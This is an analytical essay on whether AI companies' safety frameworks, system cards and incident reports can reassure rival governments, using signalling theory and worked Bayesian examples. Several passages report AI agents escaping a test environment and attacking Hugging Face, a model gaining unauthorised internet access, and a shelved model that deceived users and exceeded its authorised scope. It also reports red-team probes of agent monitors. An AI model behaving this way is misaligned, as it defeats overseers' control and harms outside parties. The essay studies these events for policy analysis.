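# AI company disclosures as a means of reassurance between states

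## What reassurance between states means and what AI companies publish

In international relations, reassurance means convincing another state that one does not intend to threaten it. Governments have usually done this themselves, by announcing troop movements, inviting observers or opening direct lines of communication. With advanced AI, companies hold much of the information that a worried foreign government would want. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish policies on severe risks, test reports on new models, accounts of accidents and joint pledges. Customers, regulators and researchers read these documents, and officials in rival states can download them too. Whether those officials then have reason to feel safer depends partly on the documents and partly on what the officials feared.

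### Why a state may fear a rival that means no harm

A government can fear another country's weapons without suspecting it of planning an attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traces this fear to the lack of any authority above states that could protect them. Each state has to protect itself, and many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. One of the paper's examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid a coast, cut off trade or isolate colonies, and the Germans knew this whatever the British government intended.

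Jervis makes two further points that are relevant to AI. Leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors, so a rival has to guard against future leaders too. The dilemma is also worst for a state that might not survive a neighbour's cheating, because it has to act on the first ambiguous sign, while a state that could survive can wait and see what the neighbour does.

AI might leave governments less time to wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up research into better AI systems and one state quickly gains a decisive lead. A government that takes this possibility seriously will worry about a foreign programme long before it produces a weapon. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent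 even against superintelligent AI, and others expect spying to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues report both objections and reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to use force in a crisis, in which case reassurance would be useful even if the danger were not real.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre disputes the label "AI arms race", which politicians often use. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises his reasons: AI is a diffuse general-purpose technology and not a weapon that anyone can count, military spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending does in real arms races, and the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states compete to safeguard themselves and not from a desire for dominance. Motives matter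 for reassurance because accurate information can calm two states that fear each other by mistake, but will only confirm the fear if one of them really does plan to attack.

### What a worried government wants to know

A government watching a foreign AI programme wants to know its capabilities, the intentions behind it, and how well the other side can control accidents. Information that is reassuring about one of these may not be reassuring about the others.

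AI capabilities are hard to judge from outside. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that existing tests of AI systems are imprecise and often don't measure what they are meant to. Two governments can therefore look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead. In the worst case, both enter a confrontation expecting to win. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre raised a similar worry about military software in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. But they also allowed that AI might make military power easier to judge by helping analysts sift intelligence.

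Intentions are even harder to judge. Horowitz and Scharre compare AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine, and having a technology with so many uses reveals little about what its owner plans to do with it. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when states could distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones, which is often impossible with general-purpose AI.

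Control over accidents is a separate matter, because a state can do harm that its leaders never ordered. If an autonomous weapon fired on another country's forces, the CNAS report notes, that country's government would not know whether to treat the shot as a deliberate signal or a malfunction. Competition makes such accidents more likely, since a military that expects its rival to deploy first may cut its testing short. Rendall and colleagues add the larger danger that people lose control of very advanced AI altogether, which would harm the developer's own country along with everyone else. So a government could trust its rival's intentions completely and still want to know how carefully the rival's developers test their models.

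### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step states take, such as notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of conflict through misunderstanding. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), thirty-five states, some from each Cold War bloc and some outside both, agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with 25,000 or more troops. The notice was meant to keep anyone from mistaking an exercise for the start of an invasion.

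CBMs are more modest than arms control, in which states give up weapons or certain uses of them. A state can announce a military exercise, for example, without giving up any tanks. The CNAS report, following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, sorts CBMs into four groups: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing on "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting the readiness of forces. Company documents could only belong to the first group. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that CBMs need a shared interest to work, and they cite cyberspace as an area where the United States, China and Russia have no clear shared interest. The usual shared interest is avoiding a war that nobody wants. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 on a communication channel for AI incidents, presumably for the same reason.

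Reassurance between states assumes that the government giving it knows the facts. A defence ministry knows how many troops it is sending to an exercise. It has no first-hand knowledge of a commercial AI model, because a company trained and tested the model and holds the results. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, warned that officials may struggle to give assurances to foreign counterparts if they do not know what capabilities exist within their own borders. A diplomat in that position has to ask the company first, but the foreign counterpart can read what the company has published without going through the diplomat.

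### What the companies publish

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company commits in advance to testing for certain severe risks, sets limits, and states what it will do when a model reaches them. A system card is a report that the company publishes with a particular model, giving its own account of the model's capabilities, the results of safety tests and the safeguards it applied.

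In an incident report, a company explains something that went wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page technical account of how its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had requested the analysis and asked the firms to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July.

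In a cross-border pledge, companies from several countries make the same promises. The most relevant example here is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which are voluntary pledges that companies announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

Unless a law requires otherwise, the company decides what goes into each of these documents, and it can even set the scope of an outside analysis of itself.

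### The 2023 workshop

The idea that such documents might calm a foreign government goes back to a workshop that OpenAI's Geopolitics Team organised with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings in August 2023. Participants came from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Of the 23 named authors, ten worked at AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Microsoft) and the others at Berkeley or at research institutes and think tanks. They wrote in a personal capacity, and some participants chose to stay anonymous. No named author listed a government or a Chinese institution as an employer. The proposal thus came largely from people on one side of the US–China rivalry, many of them at companies that write such documents. The proposal may still be sound, but it is unclear whether officials on the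 other side would find the documents reassuring.

The workshop was about foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The participants listed seven measures and were fairly frank about the problems with each.

| Measure | What it would involve | A problem the participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Direct lines between rival states, to establish who or what caused an escalation | The other side may not pick up: China's military refused a US call during the balloon crisis of February 2023 |
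| Incident sharing | A common record of failures and near misses | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Reports on a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders have trouble checking them |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Marks that identify AI-made material and its source | Attackers can remove or forge watermarks |
| Collaborative red teaming | Joint attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model | US export rules restrict what testers may share with foreigners |
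| Table-top exercises | Joint rehearsals of a crisis | Even simulations are hard to organise where trust is low |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Shared tests, and shared examples of requests that a model should refuse | Refusals only cover dangers that someone has already discovered |

System cards are on the list because states cannot fully see each other's capabilities or intentions, and Shoker and colleagues hold that accurate information generally favours stability. They admit exceptions, such as sensors good enough to find every submarine, which would weaken a deterrent that depends on hiding. But a system card has a practical advantage over most ways of informing a rival, because the reader needs no access to the model. A company can describe what its model does without revealing the research that would let others copy it.

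This rests on a distinction between performance and safety. A model's ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safeguard. States are reluctant to reveal capabilities and even more reluctant to limit them, but research on safeguards is to some extent a separate field, and Shoker and colleagues think rivals could coordinate there while keeping the rest to themselves. They also see a use for system cards after an accident, because outsiders could better interpret a military system's behaviour if its card described the ways in which operators come to rely on it too much.

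The proceedings also identify weaknesses in system cards. Companies often describe the base model, the version before safety training, while the public gets a later version or no access at all, so third parties cannot reproduce the results. This problem is worse between adversaries, who may have reasons to exaggerate their capabilities or play them down. Many system cards were also published on websites for programmers, where policymakers seldom look, and were hard for people outside machine learning to follow. Companies can fix that with better writing, but the difficulty of checking the results is harder to fix. Shoker and colleagues recommended backing system cards with joint activities such as collaborative red teaming, which would require rivals to be cooperating already.

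The biggest change from earlier thinking was in who could carry out CBMs. In 2021 the CNAS report defined CBMs as actions that states take, and its proposals were for governments and their militaries. Shoker and colleagues adopted a wider definition that includes non-governmental steps, and wrote that either AI labs or governments could carry out the measures on their list. This seems too broad for the list as a whole, since no company can open a hotline between two militaries. But it almost understates the role of companies in publishing system cards, because the company behind a commercial model is usually the only party that has the test results.

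A government that announces a military exercise is giving other states information about its own army. When a company publishes a system card, however, foreign readers learn about the company's product and still have to work out what, if anything, this implies about the government of the country where the company is based.

A document on a company's website therefore does not by itself reassure a foreign ministry. An official reading it has to ask whether a company or state with worse intentions would have lost anything by publishing the same words, and what frameworks, system cards and joint pledges, Chinese as well as Western, reveal. The official then has to judge what a company's disclosures show about its home state. Legal duties may strengthen that inference, and companies that lobby at home by invoking the foreign rival may weaken it. Governments have had several years to respond to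 such documents, and their behaviour is also evidence. Two older cases in which private firms supplied facts about security between states, the chemical industry's declarations and the images sold by satellite companies, are evidence too. They bear on the last and most practical question, whether company disclosure can replace measures that governments agree with each other.

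## When a company's disclosure counts as evidence of intent

A safety framework from a company with good intentions can read exactly like one from a company without them. Economists and political scientists call this the problem of signalling. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a qualification can distinguish able workers even if it taught them nothing, provided less able workers find it harder to earn. James Fearon adapted the idea in 1997 to states that threaten each other in a crisis. It needs further adapting for AI companies, because their disclosures are meant to reassure rather than threaten, and because the disclosures come from a company while the fear is about a state.

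### Cheap talk and a rule for updating

Cheap talk is a statement that takes the speaker no effort or sacrifice to make, whether it is true or false. A web page declaring that a company builds AI for the good of humanity is an example, because a careless company could publish the same page in an afternoon. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that such declarations cannot signal ethical intent on their own. To do so, they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and nothing ensures this while they are easy to fake. Rosenstock also notes that companies can't choose which of their signals count, because observers can learn from anything they visibly do or fail to do.

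Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a signal should change an official's mind. Suppose the official thinks that a rival state is either restrained, meaning that it would not use AI to threaten others, or aggressive. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(signal | restrained state) / P(signal | aggressive state)

The prior odds are the official's odds on restraint before seeing the signal, and the fraction compares how likely the signal is from each kind of state.

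Here is an example with invented numbers. The official starts out thinking there is a 25% chance that the rival state is restrained, which is odds of 1 to 3. The rival's leading company then signs a safety pledge, which had a probability of 0.9 if the state is restrained and 0.8 if it is aggressive. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, so the official's estimate rises to 27%. If the company instead does something costly, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 respectively, the ratio is 3.5 and the estimate rises to 54%.

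On these numbers, a refusal to sign would have been more informative than the signature. The probability of refusal is 0.1 under restraint and 0.2 under aggression, so a refusal would have lowered belief in restraint from 25% to 14%. A pledge that nearly everyone signs is mostly useful for identifying those who refuse. Companies also can't easily make up for weak pledges by signing more of them. Eleven such pledges would match the costly act only if each were independent evidence, and pledges copied from one another are not independent.

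Cost is not a term in the formula, so it matters only when it deters the aggressive state more than the restrained one, which lowers the denominator. If both kinds of state would readily take an expensive act, the act is no evidence of intent. Because the sender is a company, any doubt about whether its disclosure reflects its government's intentions moves the ratio closer to 1.

### Four kinds of cost

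Fearon described two ways of making a signal costly, which he called sinking costs and tying hands. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) observed that they differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. That allows four combinations, including two that Fearon had left out, which Quek named installment costs and reducible costs.

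| Cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example from an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public promise to pause work on dangerous models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Testing and documenting a model that stays off the market |
| Installment | Later | No | Computing power for continuous monitoring |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: the sender recovers something by keeping its word | Research that makes models easier to inspect |

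Anthropic's promise to pause shows how weakly a company's own promise can bind it. The company used to halt development of potentially dangerous models. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that in February 2026 it decided to stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Anthropic thus rewrote its promise before it had to break it. Where no law sets a penalty, a company that does this faces only the consequences that customers, staff and journalists choose to impose, and Anthropic evidently considered those less harmful than falling behind.

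The 244-page system card that Anthropic published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a sunk cost. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic did not intend to release the model to the public, because it judged the model's cybersecurity capabilities too advanced. The company cannot recover the hours it spent on the card, whatever it does later. But those hours were presumably a small expense compared with training the model, and a less scrupulous company could have paid for them too.

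OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents is an installment cost, because OpenAI has to pay it again with every run. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Quek distinguishes installments that the sender can't escape, such as the upkeep of a base that would cost more to dismantle, from those it could simply stop paying. OpenAI's monitoring is the second kind. A foreign government also can't see what OpenAI spends on monitoring, so it has to trust the company's estimate.

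Reducible costs are the hardest to find among companies. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists investment in more interpretable models as an example. The company spends the money up front and recovers some of it over time if it does build models that people can inspect. A purer example would be a large deposit with a neutral party, which the company would get back only if it kept its promises.

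Quek also tested whether people respond to these costs. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each saw one kind of cost at one of three levels (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale) and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low cost made the threat no more credible than no cost, while a high cost made it much more credible. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were low. If officials reading about AI companies react in the same way, modest expenses such as a monitoring system may not affect their judgment. It is far from certain that they would, since the participants were members of the public judging a threat between imaginary countries. However, Quek cites an earlier study in which a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much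 as the public did.

### Why restraint is harder to show than resolve

Quek's experiment, like most of the theory, concerned a threat. A state that mobilises its troops is signalling resolve, or willingness to fight. A bluffing state cares less about the prize and will sacrifice less for it, so a signal that requires a large enough sacrifice separates bluffing states from resolved ones. A state that wants to reassure has to signal instead that it would hold back even if it could win. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) shows that, because of this reversal, even a large sacrifice can fail to separate sincere states from bluffing ones.

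In one model, a state may gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, which would let it get its way in every contest of power and keep that position indefinitely. A rival who fears this might start a preventive war before the advantage arrives. The first state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not. The first state sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the first state gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

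As a hypothetical example of sunk costs, suppose that a preventive war would be a loss of 10 for the first state, and that dominance would be worth 50 to it if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to send a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 60, because the signal also gives it the chance to dominate. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state from signaling would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Under the updating rule, the rival learns nothing from the signal because the aggressive state is at least as likely as the restrained one to send it.

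Tying hands can still reassure a rival by changing what the sender has reason to do. Suppose that exploiting the advantage would bring a penalty of 60. Even an aggressive state would then leave the advantage alone, since the penalty would exceed the gain of 50. Both kinds of state would accept the penalty clause and comply with it, so the rival's belief about their intentions would stay at 25%. The rival would still be safer, but the updating rule does not reflect this because it only covers what a signal reveals about the sender. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are promising because they can change incentives in this way. One of their ideas is to keep many US AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A company has nothing on that scale that could bind its own government.

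Signals of restraint can also frighten the people they are meant to calm. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but warn that new rules might make rivals think such weapons are coming. The Mythos card has the same drawback. Anthropic gave technology partners access to the model so that defenders could prepare. A foreign ministry reading the card learns that Anthropic was cautious, but also that an American company has an unusually capable hacking tool and is sharing it with firms it chose.

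### What *Decoding Intentions* said about OpenAI and Anthropic

CSET's paper was an early attempt to apply the four costs to AI companies. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. One of the paper's three case studies compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their language models.

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. The paper treated this as a real attempt to signal commitment to safety, but judged that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it by setting off a rush among competitors. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper described the lost revenue as an installment cost and concluded that the delay made Anthropic's commitments more credible.

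The comparison is useful because it treats a business decision as more persuasive than a document. Calling the delay an installment cost is more debatable. Anthropic could end the delay whenever it liked, so this was at best an installment the sender could stop paying. According to the paper, Anthropic was also not trying to win back the lost revenue through a larger market share. But Anthropic built its brand on being the safety-first lab, as Axios puts it, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, so some of the lost revenue may have been an investment.

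Later events weakened the signal. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as at the frontier. The 2022 delay may have been sincere, but a foreign official who took it as a sign of lasting restraint would have been wrong.

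The paper caused conflict inside OpenAI within weeks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, raised it with Toner because it seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety practices and praise Anthropic's, according to an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism described. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker account, from a source familiar with the events, that Altman then played board members against each other to get her removed. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him after most of the staff protested. Axios (2023) noted that media reports had named the paper as one source of tension between him and the board.

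The episode is mildly encouraging for signalling theory. An unfavourable interpretation of a company's conduct, in a policy paper that few customers would read, led the chief executive to confront a board member. So reputational costs are real to these companies. It is less clear that a rival state cares about those costs. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments and from companies in other countries.

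### OpenAI's pause and the shelved model

In 2026 OpenAI did two things that seem to have required it to give up much more than publishing a document would. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its own actions truthfully.

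OpenAI bore the losses from both decisions, and the US government bore none. OpenAI lost most of two weeks' work on its best models, along with whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned. The lost revenue was probably modest, because customers already had a new model to pay for. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models a week before the cancellation (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

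Commercial motives explain OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra nearly as well as a concern for safety does. The model's selling point was that it would handle tasks with less human help, and few businesses would want to leave a model unsupervised if it deceives its users and oversteps its instructions. OpenAI was also preparing to list on the stock market, and a scandal over a deceptive product would have come at a bad time. The company confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it that day.

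The pauses are somewhat harder to explain away. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic was then arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore gave up time while its closest rival carried on, which a company that cared only about winning the race would have been reluctant to do. But by early September Anthropic had paused as well, and Fortune (2026) described the two companies as apparently competing to look the most attentive to safety. Once investors and the press reward a pause, less scrupulous companies have a reason to pause too, so the September pause is weaker evidence than the August one.

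Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company committed to safety would shelve such a model with probability 0.9, and one that cares only about money would do so with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an observer who starts with a 25% belief that OpenAI is committed to safety should move to 33%. The shelving is therefore some evidence of commitment, but much weaker evidence than the costly act in the earlier example.

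Even that shift concerns the company's motives, and a foreign government mostly wants to know about the state's. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, sets out what outsiders would need to be confident of. A developer must not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one or let thieves steal its technology. Its statements about risks and uses must be complete and accurate. It must not be planning deliberate harm, and if that changed, others would have to be able to see signs early enough to react. OpenAI's decisions provide mixed evidence about accidents, because the September pause shows both that the company was willing to stop and that its containment had failed. They reveal almost nothing about deliberate harm by the United States, because an American government with aggressive plans would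 have had no reason to prevent OpenAI from withdrawing a flawed commercial product.

### Shifts in power and in intentions

Patell and Guest identify two further obstacles, which would remain even if a government sent the signal itself. They call the first the power-shift problem. A state's behaviour today, while other states can still punish it, may be a poor guide to its behaviour once AI has made it far stronger. A financial penalty that would hurt a country today could matter little if AI makes that country enormously rich. Concern for its reputation may not restrain it either, since other countries would have few ways left to retaliate and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

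The other obstacle, the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. New leaders take office, and current ones may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. Let p be the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive, c the rival's loss from a preventive war, and V the rival's loss if the other state exploits its advantage. The rival refrains from preventive war only if p ≤ c/V. If it would lose 10 from war and 1,000 from subjugation, it can accept at most a 1% risk. If it would lose only 20 from subjugation, it could accept a 50% risk.

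This formula helps show how far the pessimism extends beyond fears of a decisive advantage. Type shifts are an ordinary problem. Jervis made the same point about leaders and their successors in 1978, and Anthropic's revised pause policy is a small corporate example. But in an ordinary rivalry the possible loss is limited, so a government can tolerate considerable doubt about the other side's future leaders. It is usually deciding whether to spend more on its own AI programme or tighten export controls, which it can later reverse, rather than choosing between trust and war.

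The power-shift problem depends much more on the extreme scenario. In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands works whenever the penalty is at least as large as the gain from aggression. Outside the extreme scenario the gain is smaller, and a state that breaks its word still has to deal with the same neighbours afterwards, so the damage to its reputation alone might be a large enough penalty.

Sunk costs can fail to reassure even when neither state has a decisive advantage. In the model, they fail whenever aggression offers any gain and the signal hurts aggressive and peaceful states equally. To reassure, a state must do something that would hurt an aggressor more, such as giving up a weapon that only an attacker would need. Publishing a safety framework or cancelling a chatbot does not meet this condition.

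Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain, which they consider the realistic case. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, or that it would abuse it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a foreign government sees a 20% chance that such an advantage is possible and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and starts with the same 25% belief in American restraint as before. The chance that the United States gains and abuses the advantage is then 7.5%. If subjugation would be twenty times as bad as a preventive war, the government will tolerate a risk of up to 5%. The pledge from the earlier example lowers the risk only to 7.3%, which is still above that limit. The costly act lowers it to 4.6%, so the government no longer has a reason to attack. The guarantee may not need to be permanent either, because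 a government that expects to catch up in AI within some years needs to believe in the other side's restraint only until then.

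## What safety frameworks and system cards tell a foreign government

Company documents can be useful to a foreign government even if they reveal little about anyone's intentions, because they contain facts about models, tests and accidents that foreign ministry analysts have few other lawful ways to get. The analysts have to judge how far to believe the documents and what the company has left out.

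### The parts of a safety framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is fairly typical of safety frameworks. The table takes apart the version of April 2025.

| Part | OpenAI's rule | What a foreign reader would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself | The list leaves out a government's own use of the models for war or spying |
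| Thresholds | A "High" model could widen existing routes to severe harm; a "Critical" one could open new routes | OpenAI judges whether a model has reached either level |
| Safeguards | A High model needs them before release, a Critical model already during development | OpenAI may have a High model for some time before outsiders hear of it |
| Who decides | An internal safety group recommends, company leaders decide, a board committee oversees | Nobody outside the company has a vote |
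| Amendment | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The other developer may be foreign |

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack could cripple one foreign ministry and still fall far below this threshold.

OpenAI's amendment rule is the oddest one for a foreign reader, because it would let OpenAI loosen its safeguards if a Chinese company released a dangerous model without any. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's revised promise on pausing also depends on what competitors do. An analyst should therefore read a framework as a description of what the company intends under present competition.

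Such frameworks are common. *Updates*, a list of publications by the evaluator METR, shows that by February 2025 METR had collected policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Emirati company G42.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports that assess its models against specific dangers. The second, from August 2026, had 186 pages and covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report dealt with four kinds of danger, and Anthropic raised its risk estimate for two of them, though neither rose above "low". Anthropic also admitted to a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous requests. The gap concerned chemical and biological misuse.

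A company's admission that a safeguard failed is more believable than a boast, because the company has little reason to invent its own failures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews such disclosures, thought that Anthropic had revealed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming. He added the condition that the company was not silently omitting the worst, which a foreign analyst cannot check. The admission may also lead the analyst to trust Anthropic's defences less, even if it makes the company seem more candid.

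### One system card and five questions

Suppose a foreign government's analyst has Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The analyst's ministry wants to know how capable the model is, whether someone could misuse it against the country, whether Anthropic controls it, what stronger models remain unreleased, and which models the American military and intelligence services use.

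The card is most informative about capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses its tests on biological threats, autonomy and cyberattacks, its index of progress across models, and its report by METR on what Mythos 5.2 can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before release, the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A foreign government can check some of this by using Fable, which is on general sale, though Anthropic does not offer its models in China.

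Test scores become less useful as models improve. Ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too well for the results to separate a strong model from a stronger one. An analyst can then tell little more than that the model can do at least what the test requires.

These disclosures only partly answer a foreign analyst's questions about misuse. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing what Anthropic regards as beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. The arrangement should make it harder for a criminal to use the model against a foreign hospital. But it does nothing to stop an approved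 organisation from doing so, and Anthropic, an American company, decides which organisations to approve.

The card addresses control in sections on alignment (whether the model pursues what its developers intend), the model's behaviour as an agent, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. But Mowshowitz describes the section on alignment risk as a "delta", an update to an earlier assessment, so the analyst needs that assessment too. Mowshowitz also accuses Anthropic of misleading readers about one of the autonomy risks.

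Outside tests suggest that control is imperfect. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. These results reflect poorly on the monitoring, but both companies let outsiders look for weaknesses and report finding them.

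A system card describes the model it accompanies, so an analyst usually has to look elsewhere for evidence about stronger models that the company has kept back. The April card for Mythos Preview was an exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows how much these hidden models matter. Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with progress that jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the scores of internal models rule this out.

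System cards do not cover military and intelligence use, because they describe a model and not its customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that only people working in classified environments can use. The announcement confirms that such models exist, but what the agencies do with them is secret, and Anthropic may not know all of it. For a ministry worried about an American attack, how these agencies use the models is probably the most important of the five questions, and even a completely truthful card for a commercial model would not answer it.

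The analyst should also save a dated copy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June and had a list of corrections two days later. Most fixed trivial errors, such as wrong labels on figures, but one corrected the description of a set of safeguards.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside account of a frontier developer's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

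METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

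The range matters a great deal to a rival. Suppose a foreign developer starts level with Anthropic and continues at the old pace. After a year, it would be behind by 0.3 years of progress at that pace if the true figure is 1.3, and by two years if it is 3. A government might not worry about the smaller gap, but the larger one would look like the start of the decisive lead that some governments fear.

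Better evidence could narrow the range, but METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. The terms of the assessment let the company redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information.

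The missing evidence might not have settled the matter. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain. Still, the foreign analyst did not see the evidence that METR's staff saw, so the analyst can follow the argument from AECI but has to take the rest on trust.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* suggests that the secrecy depends on the topic. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Companies seem more willing to publish evidence about whether they control their models than about how fast they are improving them. That would suit a foreign government worried about accidents, but not one worried about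 falling behind.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

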